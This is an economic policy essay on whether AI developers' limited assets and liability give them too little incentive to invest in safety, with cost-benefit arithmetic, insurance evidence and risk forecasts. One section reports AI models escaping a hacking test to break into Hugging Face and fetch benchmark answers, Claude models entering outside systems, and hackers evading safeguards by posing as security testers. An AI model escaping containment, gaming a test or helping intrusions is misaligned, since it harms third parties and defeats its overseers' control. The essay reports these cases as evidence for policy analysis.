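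### Why limited assets mean too little care

Let *x* be the amount a company spends on care, *p*(*x*) the probability of an accident, and *L* the loss if one happens. More care lowers the probability, but each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before. The socially best level of care, *x\**, minimizes spending plus expected damage, *x* + *p*(*x*)*L*. At *x\**, the last dollar spent prevents one dollar of expected damage, so −*p′*(*x\**) = 1/*L*.

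Suppose the company must pay for any accident it causes but has assets of only *A*. It minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)min(*L*, *A*). If *A* is at least *L*, the company faces the same problem as society and chooses *x\**. If *A* is smaller, the company stops when −*p′*(*x*) = 1/*A*. Since 1/*A* is larger than 1/*L*, another dollar of care at that point would still reduce expected harm by more than a dollar. The company therefore spends less than *x\**, and the shortfall grows as *A* shrinks relative to *L*.

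Baker (2026), in *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design*, supposes a $5 trillion AI accident with a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, and a company that could lose at most $400 billion. The expected loss is $500 million for society but $40 million for the company. Baker's figures imply that each $20 million spent on safety cuts the chance of the accident to a tenth of what it was. The company would then spend $13.3 million, while society would want it to spend $35.2 million. The extra money would cut the chance from about 1 in 46,000 to about 1 in 576,000. The company's spending therefore leaves the risk 12.5 times as high as society would want, which is also the ratio of $5 trillion to $400 billion.

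*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a study of frontier AI, reports strong evidence of the judgment-proof effect in research on environmental liability, but adds that for companies with considerable assets the effect matters only in large catastrophes. The evidence about polluters therefore supports the mechanism but is little guide to how large the effect is for a company worth a trillion dollars.

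### A $5 trillion cyberattack

Baker took the $5 trillion from Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst who was the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Ball described himself to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours as a "regulation sceptic". In the passage Baker quotes, Ball imagines that a malicious actor uses a model released by Anthropic for a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage. Anthropic was then worth about $800 billion, so a lawsuit for the full amount would leave it deeply insolvent. Ball concluded that companies have "little incentive" to avoid such harms if doing so is costly today.

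Suppose a safety measure costs $1 billion and cuts the chance of this attack by 0.05 percentage points, or 1 in 2,000. It prevents $2.5 billion of expected damage, $1.5 billion more than it costs, so society should want it. But the company's owners can lose only $800 billion, so the measure is worth $400 million to them and they turn it down. Ball's "little incentive" is slightly too strong, because the owners would pay up to $400 million for the same protection.

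The calculation assumes that the measure costs only $1 billion. If the measure delays a useful model, customers lose too, and the company will not count all of their loss. If the delay cost customers $2 billion, the total cost would be $3 billion, more than the $2.5 billion of damage the measure prevents. Someone who argues from the incentive gap therefore has to count what outsiders lose from extra care as well as what they gain.

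The discussion so far has assumed *strict liability*, under which the company pays for any accident it causes. Under a *negligence* rule it pays only if it took less than proper care, and Shavell showed that this makes the judgment-proof problem milder. Suppose the chance of the attack is 0.2 percent without the measure and 0.15 percent with it, and a court would regard leaving it out as negligent. A company that buys the measure then avoids all of its expected liability, which is 0.2 percent of $800 billion, or $1.6 billion. That is more than the measure's $1 billion cost, so the company buys it.

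A negligence rule works only if the court can tell which precautions a careful developer would have taken, and frontier AI has few settled standards. The rule also doesn't make a company pay for harm that occurs despite proper care. The remaining 0.15 percent chance of catastrophe is an expected loss of $7.5 billion, so a careful company may build and release a model that is worth only $5 billion to the company and its customers combined. Shavell pointed out that negligence law has this second defect even when the company could afford to pay.

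### What the leading developers could pay

Ball's figure for Anthropic is out of date. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 and closed that day at a valuation of about $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The same article put SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI business, at about $1.95 trillion and Microsoft at $3.8 trillion. In December, EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) reported that OpenAI was seeking a private valuation of $1.25 trillion. The table applies the same $1 billion measure to each company and assumes that a $5 trillion judgment would wipe out its owners.

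| Company | Value | Gain to owners from the measure | Do they buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, as Ball valued it | $0.80tn | $0.40bn | No |
| OpenAI | $1.25tn | $0.63bn | No |
| Anthropic, after its first day of trading | $1.75tn | $0.88bn | No |
| SpaceX | $1.95tn | $0.98bn | No |
| Microsoft | $3.80tn | $1.90bn | Yes |

At a market value of $2 trillion the owners would just break even, and Anthropic briefly passed that level on its first day of trading. Rising share prices have therefore nearly closed the gap for this measure, but not for weaker ones. At $1.75 trillion, Anthropic would still reject any $1 billion measure that cut the chance of disaster by between 0.02 and 0.057 percentage points, although society would want all of them. For a larger disaster the range is wider.

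A company's market value is a fair guide to what its owners could lose, but a poor guide to what victims could collect, because victims can take only the money and property that still exist. Baker treated the two as the same, reasoning that a company worth $800 billion would go bankrupt once it owed about $400 billion and that this was the most it could lose. But if a $400 billion judgment bankrupts the company, its owners lose the whole $800 billion, so their incentive to avoid the judgment is twice what Baker calculated.

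Anthropic could pay much less than $1.75 trillion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's prospectus, found about $131 billion on hand and commitments to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power. The share sales in November raised another $119.5 billion before expenses. Even if the company kept all of this money, about $250 billion would cover 5% of a $5 trillion loss, and its suppliers would want some of it too.

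Insurance would add very little to what a developer could pay. In October 2025, OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised by Insurance Journal (2025), though one person familiar with the policy thought the figure was significantly lower. Even $300 million is only 0.006 percent of $5 trillion. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) compared the $300 million with the $60 billion that OpenAI had raised from investors.

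Anthropic told prospective shareholders that its insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). The company doubted that one insurer, or even the whole industry, had the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophe (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*). Its insurance had not fully covered even a $1.5 billion copyright settlement (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

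Insurers' caution is only part of the explanation, because a judgment-proof company also has little reason to want cover. If the person with $30,000 in Shavell's example insured against the full $100,000 loss, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. Whether a government should require developers to buy insurance is a question about remedies.

### Losses that never become the company's debt

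Courts often don't make developers pay for all the harm they cause, even when an accident is small enough that the developer could afford to. In most American states, a wrongful-death award covers what the survivors lost, mainly income and companionship, and leaves out what the life was worth to the person who died. Federal agencies value preventing a death at roughly $13 million. If courts awarded $3 million a death, an accident that killed 1,000 people would cost a solvent company $3 billion, against a social loss of $13 billion. A million deaths would be a loss of $13 trillion, more than twice the value of any company in the world.

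A second reason a developer might not pay is that victims may be unable to show who harmed them. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* distinguishes the insolvent defendant from the "disappearing" one, who could pay but is never held responsible. A company with a one in four chance of being held liable for a $100 million harm expects to pay only $25 million. Courts could correct this by charging $400 million when they do hold the company liable. But the two problems compound each other for the largest harms, because a company can't pay more than it is worth. For a company worth $1.75 trillion, fourfold damages fall short once the harm exceeds about $440 billion.

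Tracing harm to an AI model is likely to be hard. Someone attacked with the help of a chatbot may not know which chatbot it was, and the developer can argue that the attacker would have found the same information elsewhere. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) finds nearly insurmountable barriers to compensation even for customers of AI legal services, who at least know which product they used. They would have to prove causation and fault without money for a lawyer, and the terms of service often limit the provider's liability.

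The legal scholar Kolt extends the argument to harms so diffuse that no single victim has much reason to sue, such as automated systems that gradually distort public debate. Kolt is right that developers bear little of this cost, but the conclusion that the case for regulation is clear needs more evidence. Kolt's main evidence of neglect is that about two percent of papers at a leading AI conference concerned safety, which doesn't show how much care companies take or how much care would be worth its cost.

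In Ball's example, the company could also argue that it isn't liable because a criminal carried out the attack. American courts often don't hold a careless party responsible for someone else's deliberate crime unless it should have foreseen the crime. If victims had only an even chance of overcoming this defence, and the company lost nothing unless they won, the $1 billion measure would be worth $0.44 billion to Anthropic at its November value, about the same as in Ball's original example. But the defence may be weaker for AI developers than for most companies. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its most capable models could help malicious actors pursue dangerous weapons, so it would have trouble arguing that nobody could have foreseen such a crime.

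Victims abroad have even fewer options. In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide subsidiary's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. A federal judge in New York sent the victims' lawsuits back to India, where the company settled for $470 million in 1989. A model available over the internet can do damage in countries where its developer has no assets to seize. American regulators may also undercount victims abroad, because Circular A-4 emphasizes effects on Americans.

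Future people cannot sue. In a speech published by the Australian Treasury (2026), the economist and minister Andrew Leigh argued that human extinction differs from an ordinary large loss because it ends all future welfare, and that existing institutions are likely to spend too little on preventing it. Philosophers dispute whether people who are never born lose anything, but the harm to the 8.2 billion people alive today would be enough to create the incentive gap either way.

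### Reputation and the value of staying in business

The argument so far assumes that a developer loses money only when a court orders it to pay. In practice, it could lose customers, staff and its freedom to operate long before a trial. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors it might not develop adequate safety measures fast enough, which could bring "safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm". Anthropic also warned that an accident involving any company's frontier AI could damage its business, even if its own models were not at fault.

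For modest accidents, the fall in a developer's market value can easily exceed the harm. If an incident did $2 billion of damage and Anthropic's shares fell by 1 percent, its owners would lose $17.5 billion. They would then want more care than the damage alone could justify, whatever the courts did. A more valuable company has good reason to prevent larger accidents, and this covers most of the accidents people have experienced.

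Anthropic has taken costly precautions that no law required. In November 2026 it delayed training its next model and asked for mandatory checks on AI (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?*). This is evidence against the claim that developers have no incentive to be careful, but it doesn't show that they are careful enough, because Shavell's judgment-proof company also takes some care unless its assets are tiny. Judging whether a company takes enough care would require knowing which precautions it rejected and how much they would have benefited everyone else. Anthropic also told investors that delaying or withholding a model could hurt its competitive position, so rivals affect how much care it can take.

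Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that the company had far less to say about risks to everyone else. This is weak evidence of indifference, since securities law requires a company to describe the risks to its investors. But it helps explain why disclosure to shareholders cannot close the gap between a developer's losses and the public's. Shareholders need to know whether a disaster would make their shares worthless, but if it would, their loss is the same whether the damage is $2 trillion or $20 trillion.

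### If everyone dies, so do the founders

Extinction differs from a cyberattack in that the people who run the company would be among the victims. Some writers conclude that developers already have every reason to avoid it, and that a fully rational and well-informed company would not take such a risk. Financial penalties cannot deter a disaster that would end all companies and courts, so fear for one's own life is the main private incentive left.

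That fear can justify spending on safety. Suppose a founder owns 1 percent of a developer, and a safety measure would cut the chance that AI kills everyone by 1 in 2,000. At the official value of $13 million per life, an ordinary American would pay $6,500 for that reduction. Suppose the founder, who is very rich, would pay $20 million. Because the founder bears only 1 percent of the company's spending, they would support the measure at any cost up to $2 billion. The $1 billion measure that looked unprofitable in Ball's example would then go ahead.

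But everyone else on Earth would benefit from the measure too. If they valued their lives at an average of only $1 million, each would pay $500 for the reduction in risk, or $4.1 trillion in total for 8.2 billion people. If the measure cost $10 billion or $100 billion, the founder would reject it, although it would be worth far more than its cost. Sharing the danger makes the founder willing to pay for some safety, but not for the benefit to everyone else.

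The rewards are also shared much less evenly than the danger. A founder who releases a model early may gain several billion dollars, while a stranger on another continent faces the same chance of death and gains only a slightly better chatbot. The founder can therefore reasonably accept a gamble that the stranger would refuse.

Ordinary shareholders' interests are closer to the public's. A pension fund that holds a little of every large company would lose heavily on the rest of its portfolio in a $5 trillion cyberattack, so it has reason to favour precautions that Anthropic's founders might reject. But its vote counts for little, because the founders remain largely in control through a special class of share, according to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus.

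Staff can protest by leaving. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* reports that an Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026, warning that frontier developers were "gambling with our lives", and that a colleague put the odds of human extinction from AI above 10 percent. Most of their colleagues stayed, but this doesn't show that they were unafraid. A researcher who quits gives up a salary, and the danger hardly changes if the company hires a replacement. Some may also believe they can make the models safer by staying.

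### Thinking the risk is small

A founder might also reject a precaution because they sincerely believe the danger is tiny. Suppose everyone else thinks the $1 billion measure would cut the chance of a $5 trillion loss by 0.05 percentage points, but the founder thinks it would cut it by only 0.005. On the founder's estimate, the measure prevents $250 million of expected damage, so the founder would turn it down even if the company were liable for the whole loss and could pay it.

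This founder disagrees with the rest of society, but that is not an externality. There would be an externality if a founder accepted the 0.05 points but rejected the measure anyway because most of the $5 trillion loss would fall on other people. The two cases can be distinguished by making the company liable for the entire loss, which would change the second founder's decision but not the first's. The first founder is like the overconfident developer in the theft example, and a rule would help only if the regulator's estimate were better than the founder's.

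In practice, a developer's limited liability is hard to separate from its misjudgment of the risk, because a company that would bear only part of a loss also gains less from finding out how likely the loss is. It may underfund research on the danger and then sincerely report that it has seen no evidence of it. People also tend to believe what suits them, and a founder with billions of dollars in shares has a strong reason to think the product safe. Low estimates from developers therefore deserve some suspicion, though they could still be right.

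Honest disagreement about risk can be dangerous even without an externality. Suppose five developers each estimate the risk of releasing a similar model, and four decide to wait. The fifth releases its model because it has the lowest estimate, but that also makes it the developer most likely to be too optimistic. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) lists such "winner's curse dynamics" separately from developers' inability to pay. Full liability would not stop the fifth developer, because it does not expect to cause harm.

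## How likely and how large are catastrophic harms?

Most of the numbers in the argument about judgment-proof developers are invented. Ball chose the $5 trillion in damage from a hypothetical cyberattack to make a point, and the precaution that cuts the attack's probability by 1 in 2,000 was made up to keep the arithmetic easy. A strict test needs estimates based on evidence. The strongest evidence is harm that has already happened to people outside AI companies, followed by experiments on misuse and then developers' assessments of their own models. Surveys and market prices address catastrophe most directly but are the hardest to check.

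### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI models broke out of a test at OpenAI and into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI (2026), one was GPT-5.6 Sol and another was an internal research prototype that it never intended to release. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill, and had made them less likely to refuse hacking tasks so that it could measure their full ability.

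The test machines had no direct connection to the internet and could install software only through an intermediary program. The models found and exploited a flaw in that program that its maker did not know about. They then worked their way through OpenAI's research network to a machine that was online, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and went to fetch them. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that, in this attack, a malicious dataset ran code on one of the company's processing machines, and the intruder then collected credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend.

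Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, dates the attack to 9–13 July. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose models were responsible, and OpenAI said on 21 July that they were its own. OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the activity. According to Forlini, Reuters reported that OpenAI did not realise its models were responsible until after Hugging Face's announcement.

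The harm occurred during internal testing, and one of the models was a prototype that no customer would ever use. A licence to deploy would therefore not have prevented it, but a duty to isolate and monitor the test machines might have.

Hugging Face had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in forensic specialists, and it advised its users to replace their access tokens. It found no sign that the intruder had altered the public models on its site. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reported that the chief executive, Clément Delangue, had asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power and complete records of the models' actions, and that OpenAI had agreed to neither. The $100 million is an opening demand, so it is a poor measure of the damage.

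*The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI used 3 million hours of GPU time to investigate the hack. Three infrastructure experts valued that time at $4 million to $15 million. OpenAI also slowed its research to tighten security while it was preparing to go public. Its losses may well have matched Hugging Face's, and better containment would probably have saved OpenAI more than it cost. The accident therefore looks more like a developer misjudging its own risks than one knowingly imposing costs on others.

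Similar accidents at Anthropic are harder to explain that way. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which Claude models had entered the real systems of three outside organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In the most serious case, a model took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another, a model published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran.

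The earliest of these incidents dated from April, and neither of the two victims that Anthropic first reached had noticed anything. A victim who never notices an intrusion cannot sue or complain, so the developer pays nothing unless it looks for such incidents itself. Anthropic looked, and published what it found, only after a rival's accident had made the news. This is an incentive gap, even though the harm was small. A duty to review test records and notify victims would address it cheaply.

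Criminals and governments have also deliberately used commercial models to cause harm. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that Chinese state-backed hackers had used Claude against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* reports that they got past the safeguards by presenting their commands as legitimate security testing. Anthropic still controlled the model and could close the accounts, so this harm came from deployment and is little evidence about the harms of training.

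None of these cases killed anyone or caused losses that would be serious for a large company, but they show that capability tests can give warning. Barry writes in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* that expert assessments and benchmark scores had already led the research group Epoch AI to expect that frontier models could carry out such an attack.

### Could a chatbot help a novice make a weapon?

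Researchers cannot wait for a case of biological misuse to study the risk, so they run trials in which some people get a model, others get only the internet, and both groups attempt a safe task that needs skills similar to those misuse would require.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a laboratory to complete tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these, 77 could use models without the filters that normally block dangerous questions, and the other 76 worked without models. Four people with models finished the core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five without them (6.6 percent).

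So few people finished that the trial could not have detected a moderate effect. Participants with models got further on nearly every step, and 69 percent of them grew cells successfully, compared with 55 percent of those without. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated a model multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models of mid-2025 may have done nothing for novices or doubled their chances of success, but a tenfold improvement is very unlikely.

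Novices gain much more from models when the work is done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of digital biology problems. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported a similar finding from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models: a model makes a non-expert almost five times as likely to write a feasible procedure for recovering a virus. The institute has also seen novices succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, which is more worrying than the result of the large trial.

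Trials of attack planning fall somewhere in between. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), most of whom worked at Amazon, asked people with very little training to plan attacks meant to cause at least 100 casualties. Some used only a search engine, some used a model from the start, and some wrote a plan without a model and revised it with one the next day. Experts then scored the plans without knowing what help each person had. The study covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons but confirmed a material improvement only for radiological ones.

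*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a November trial in which ten novices used a pre-release version of the Beam model and ten used Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model, to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous flu virus. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. The developer concluded that neither model gives novices material help, but so many zeros could also mean that the task was too hard to finish in five hours, even with a useful model.

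Nearly all these trials recruited novices, the people least likely to succeed with or without help. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that users with basic university training may benefit more, because they can ask sharper questions and judge the answers. The models have also improved. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 was already outscoring 94 percent of virologists on laboratory troubleshooting questions in their own specialties (METR 2026). *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's April 2026 safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes a later trial in which participants wrote virology procedures. Those who used Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for those who used an older model, and nobody produced a complete procedure.

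### What developers report about their own models

Controlled trials take months, so the newest evidence usually comes from the developers. Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5 model could help with known chemical and biological weapons but did not cross its threshold for novel ones. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. After the break-ins of 2026, Anthropic also raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

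On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. A "Critical" rating can come too late to warn of harm. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High", and Sol took part in the attack on Hugging Face, though alongside a more capable prototype.

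A developer has some reason to understate a danger that would delay its product, and some reason to exaggerate one that makes its product look powerful. Outsiders may also be unable to check these ratings. Even an accurate rating would measure only what a model can do, while the probability of a disaster also depends on who gets access, what they want and how well the victims defend themselves. A rating of "low" therefore doesn't provide a probability that can be multiplied by $5 trillion to estimate the expected harm.

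### Asking experts for a number

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction, or something similarly permanent and severe, was 5 percent. When the question specified that humans had failed to control the AI, the median rose to 10 percent, even though the narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one. Different respondents answered each version, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the answers evidently depend on the wording.

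*Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023) reports on a Forecasting Research Institute tournament that brought together specialists and superforecasters, people with excellent records on shorter-term questions. The median AI specialist gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. Months of argument, with prizes for persuasive reasoning, barely narrowed the gap. The superforecasters' records don't settle who is right, because nobody has a record of predicting extinctions. Both groups also underestimated how quickly AI would progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance, and specialists 8.6 percent, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. An AI reached that standard in July 2025.

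In a 2025 study by the same institute, specialists estimated the chance of a more concrete harm, a deliberate or accidental human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median estimate was 0.3 percent a year, rising to 1.5 percent if AI models matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. At the official value of $13 million a life, 100,000 deaths are a loss of $1.3 trillion, so the extra 1.2 percentage points amount to about $16 billion of expected harm a year. Harm on that scale would easily justify expensive precautions.

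OpenAI's o3 passed that test within months, but the trial by Hong and colleagues gives reason to doubt the forecast. The forecast implies that AI multiplies the risk by five, while the trial's upper estimate for a novice's gain on a typical task is a factor of 2.6. Both could be right if most of the extra danger comes from trained people, or from models newer than those of mid-2025. But forecasters had also misjudged the trial, with the median forecaster expecting 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the group with models to finish.

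### Do markets expect a disaster?

Investors lose money when they are wrong, so some economists trust market prices more than surveys. The economist Tyler Cowen, who signed the July statement on AI, has challenged people worried about AI risk to turn their fears into predictions that an investor could trade on. On this view, people who really expect disaster should be willing to bet on it.

Interest rates are the most natural place to look. In *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* (2023), Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that rates should rise whether people expect AI to bring riches or extinction. People who expect to be much richer later have little need to save, and people who expect to die have even less. With fewer savers, borrowers must offer more. A textbook formula puts the real interest rate, the rate after inflation, at

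*r* = *ρ* + *δ* + *θg*,

where *ρ* measures impatience, *δ* is the annual chance of extinction, *g* is the growth of consumption, and *θ* measures how fast an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. If impatience is 1 percent, growth is 2 percent and *θ* is 1, the rate is 3 percent. A 10 percent annual chance of extinction would raise it to 13 percent, and 30 percent growth would raise it to 31 percent.

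Thirty-year inflation-protected US government bonds yielded roughly 2.5 percent in 2025, so their buyers expected neither very rapid growth nor catastrophe. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), found that long-term yields fell on average around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. In a standard model, this means that investors lowered their expectations of growth or became less worried about extreme outcomes.

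These prices are enough to refute the claim that the average investor expects imminent doom, but not to detect smaller risks. The specialists' 3 percent risk, spread evenly to 2100, comes to 0.04 percent a year, which would add 0.04 percentage points to the interest rate. Bond yields often move by more than that in a day. Share prices are no more sensitive, since a 1 in 2,000 chance of a disaster that wiped out Anthropic would reduce its $1.75 trillion value by less than $1 billion.

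In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, Yglesias (2026) replies to Cowen that people worried about AI safety have mostly given bullish advice, such as buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia. They believe that AI will become extremely powerful and that this might end in extinction, but investors care mainly about the first belief, which AI optimists share. Yglesias admits it is a little embarrassing for the worriers that their view is so hard to distinguish from optimism.

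Market prices also need not reflect extinction risk, because people with unusual knowledge of it have little reason to trade on it. Someone who bets against AI companies makes money if the companies fail, but not if everyone is dead. The only way to profit is to spend the money beforehand. Suppose someone believes there is a 10 percent chance that everyone dies within ten years, and a bank will lend them $100,000 at 4 percent, repayable in one sum of $148,000 at the end. They see a 90 percent chance of having to repay it, so to them the effective interest rate is 2.9 percent. That modest discount is useful only to someone who wants to spend more now, and a bank will not lend them millions on those terms.

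Cowen's challenge is stronger for disasters after which financial markets would still function. Someone who expects a $5 trillion cyberattack can buy options that pay out when share prices crash, and would probably survive to collect the money. The absence of such bets is some evidence that few investors think an attack like this is likely soon, though we still cannot tell from it whether the chance is 1 in 2,000 or zero.

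Insurers seem more nervous. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from some business policies. But an insurer can refuse cover without expecting large losses. Suppose it covers 10,000 firms, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $1 million AI accident each year. If the accidents are unrelated, the insurer pays about ten claims a year, or $10 million. If every firm uses the same model and it fails everywhere at once, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in a bad one. The expected loss is $10 million a year in both cases, but only the second could bankrupt the insurer. Exclusions therefore show that insurers fear many claims at once or cannot estimate the odds, not that disaster is likely.

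### How much is a small risk worth preventing?

Even a small probability of catastrophe can justify heavy spending. The Stanford economist Charles Jones, in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), starts from the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of a year's output to deal with a disease that threatened to kill roughly 0.3 percent of the population. Many experts put the risk from AI at least that high.

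Jones then uses the value people place on small reductions in their own risk of death. At $10 million a life, removing a 1 percent risk is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's output per American. Across 340 million people, this comes to $34 trillion. Spread over ten years, it is $3.4 trillion a year, or about 11 percent of a $30 trillion economy, and over twenty years it is about 6 percent. The calculation counts only people alive today.

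It also assumes that the money removes the whole risk, which is far too generous. Jones's full model allows for diminishing returns. If *δ*(*s*) is the risk that remains after each person has spent *s*, and *V* is the value of a life, people should keep spending until −*δ′*(*s*)*V* = 1, when the last dollar buys a dollar's worth of safety. If even the first dollar buys less than that, they should spend nothing. In most of the cases Jones tried, spending at least 1 percent of output a year was justified.

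A more cautious variant uses the tournament's forecasts and assumes that a safety programme running until 2100 would remove only a tenth of the risk. It ignores discounting and population growth.

| Forecast of extinction from AI by 2100 | Risk removed | Worth per American | Justified spending per year | Share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 0.38% | 0.038 points | $3,800 | $17bn | 0.06% |
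| AI specialists, 3% | 0.3 points | $30,000 | $136bn | 0.45% |

Even the superforecasters' figure would justify spending about twice the annual budget of the National Science Foundation. So someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely can still think that work to prevent it is worth funding. The weak point is the assumption that a programme would remove a tenth of the risk, because nobody has measured how much safety spending reduces it. The calculation also includes the value of safety work that developers would do without any rule, while a strict test counts only the work they would not otherwise do.

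### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Jones multiplies a probability by a loss. The economist Martin Weitzman argued that this method can fail for the worst disasters. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he proved a "dismal theorem" that, under certain assumptions, society should be willing to pay an unlimited amount to reduce a risk, however unlikely the worst outcomes are.

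Worse disasters are rarer, but they also make an extra dollar more valuable to survivors. Suppose an extra dollar becomes four times as valuable each time income halves. If each further halving is a tenth as likely as the one before, it adds 4/10 as much to the expected value of an extra dollar, and the total stays finite. If each further halving is half as likely, it adds 4/2, or twice as much, and the total grows without limit. Economists call this second pattern a *fat tail*. Weitzman thought fat tails arise because nobody can learn the odds of a very rare event from a short record.

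In reply, the economist William Nordhaus showed in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and the value of a dollar rises without limit as income approaches zero. People don't behave as if the second condition were true. Taken literally, it means that society would give up nearly all its income to prevent an asteroid strike with any probability above zero. Nordhaus added that people can learn and change course, so a climate catastrophe would require high sensitivity to carbon, severe damage and a failure to respond, all at once.

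Weitzman's point about ignorance fits AI well, since the record of powerful AI is much shorter than that of the climate. Nordhaus's reply also applies, at least to disasters that unfold slowly enough for people to respond. Nobody could change course after extinction, but even that loss is finite if we value lives as people value their own. At the average of $1 million a life used in the founder example, cutting the probability of extinction by one in a million is worth $8.2 billion, which a regulator can compare with the cost of a rule.

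An unlimited loss would be useless as a guide to policy anyway, because a government would have to give the same weight to every conceivable catastrophe. That includes those that stopping AI might fail to prevent, such as a pandemic for which AI would have found the vaccine.

### Pricing a disaster that has not happened

*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes improving the estimates by having the federal government require insurers to price hypothetical scenarios for the most severe AI risks, as it has for years with terrorist attacks. Congress created the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program after the attacks of September 2001, and under it the government shares insurers' losses from terrorism. When the Treasury collects data from the insurers each year, it also describes an imaginary attack and asks what it would cost them.

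For AI, the Treasury might describe a model that disables a payment network for two weeks and ask each insurer how much it would owe. The answers would show which losses insurers cover, which they exclude, and whether a single event could bankrupt several of them. The exercise would be cheap, and nobody would have to agree that the event is likely.

Starting from a given attack is also the exercise's main limitation, because it lets an insurer estimate the size of the loss but not its probability, which experts disagree about much more. Insurance payouts would also leave out most of the harm in the worst cases, because many losses are uninsured and no policy covers extinction. The exercise would be most useful for cyberattacks and other disasters costing up to a few trillion dollars, where the size of the loss determines whether a developer could pay for it.

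### From millions to trillions

The largest losses that anyone has documented are tiny beside those that drive the argument for regulating frontier training.

| Event | Estimated loss | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, 2026 | $4–15 million | Experts' valuation of the chips' time |
| NotPetya, a Russian military cyberattack, 2017 | About $10 billion | White House estimate; no AI involved |
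| Attack on a major payments system | $3.5 trillion over five years | Scenario by the insurance market Lloyd's of London, 2023 |
| Ball's AI-assisted cyberattack | $5 trillion | Hypothetical |

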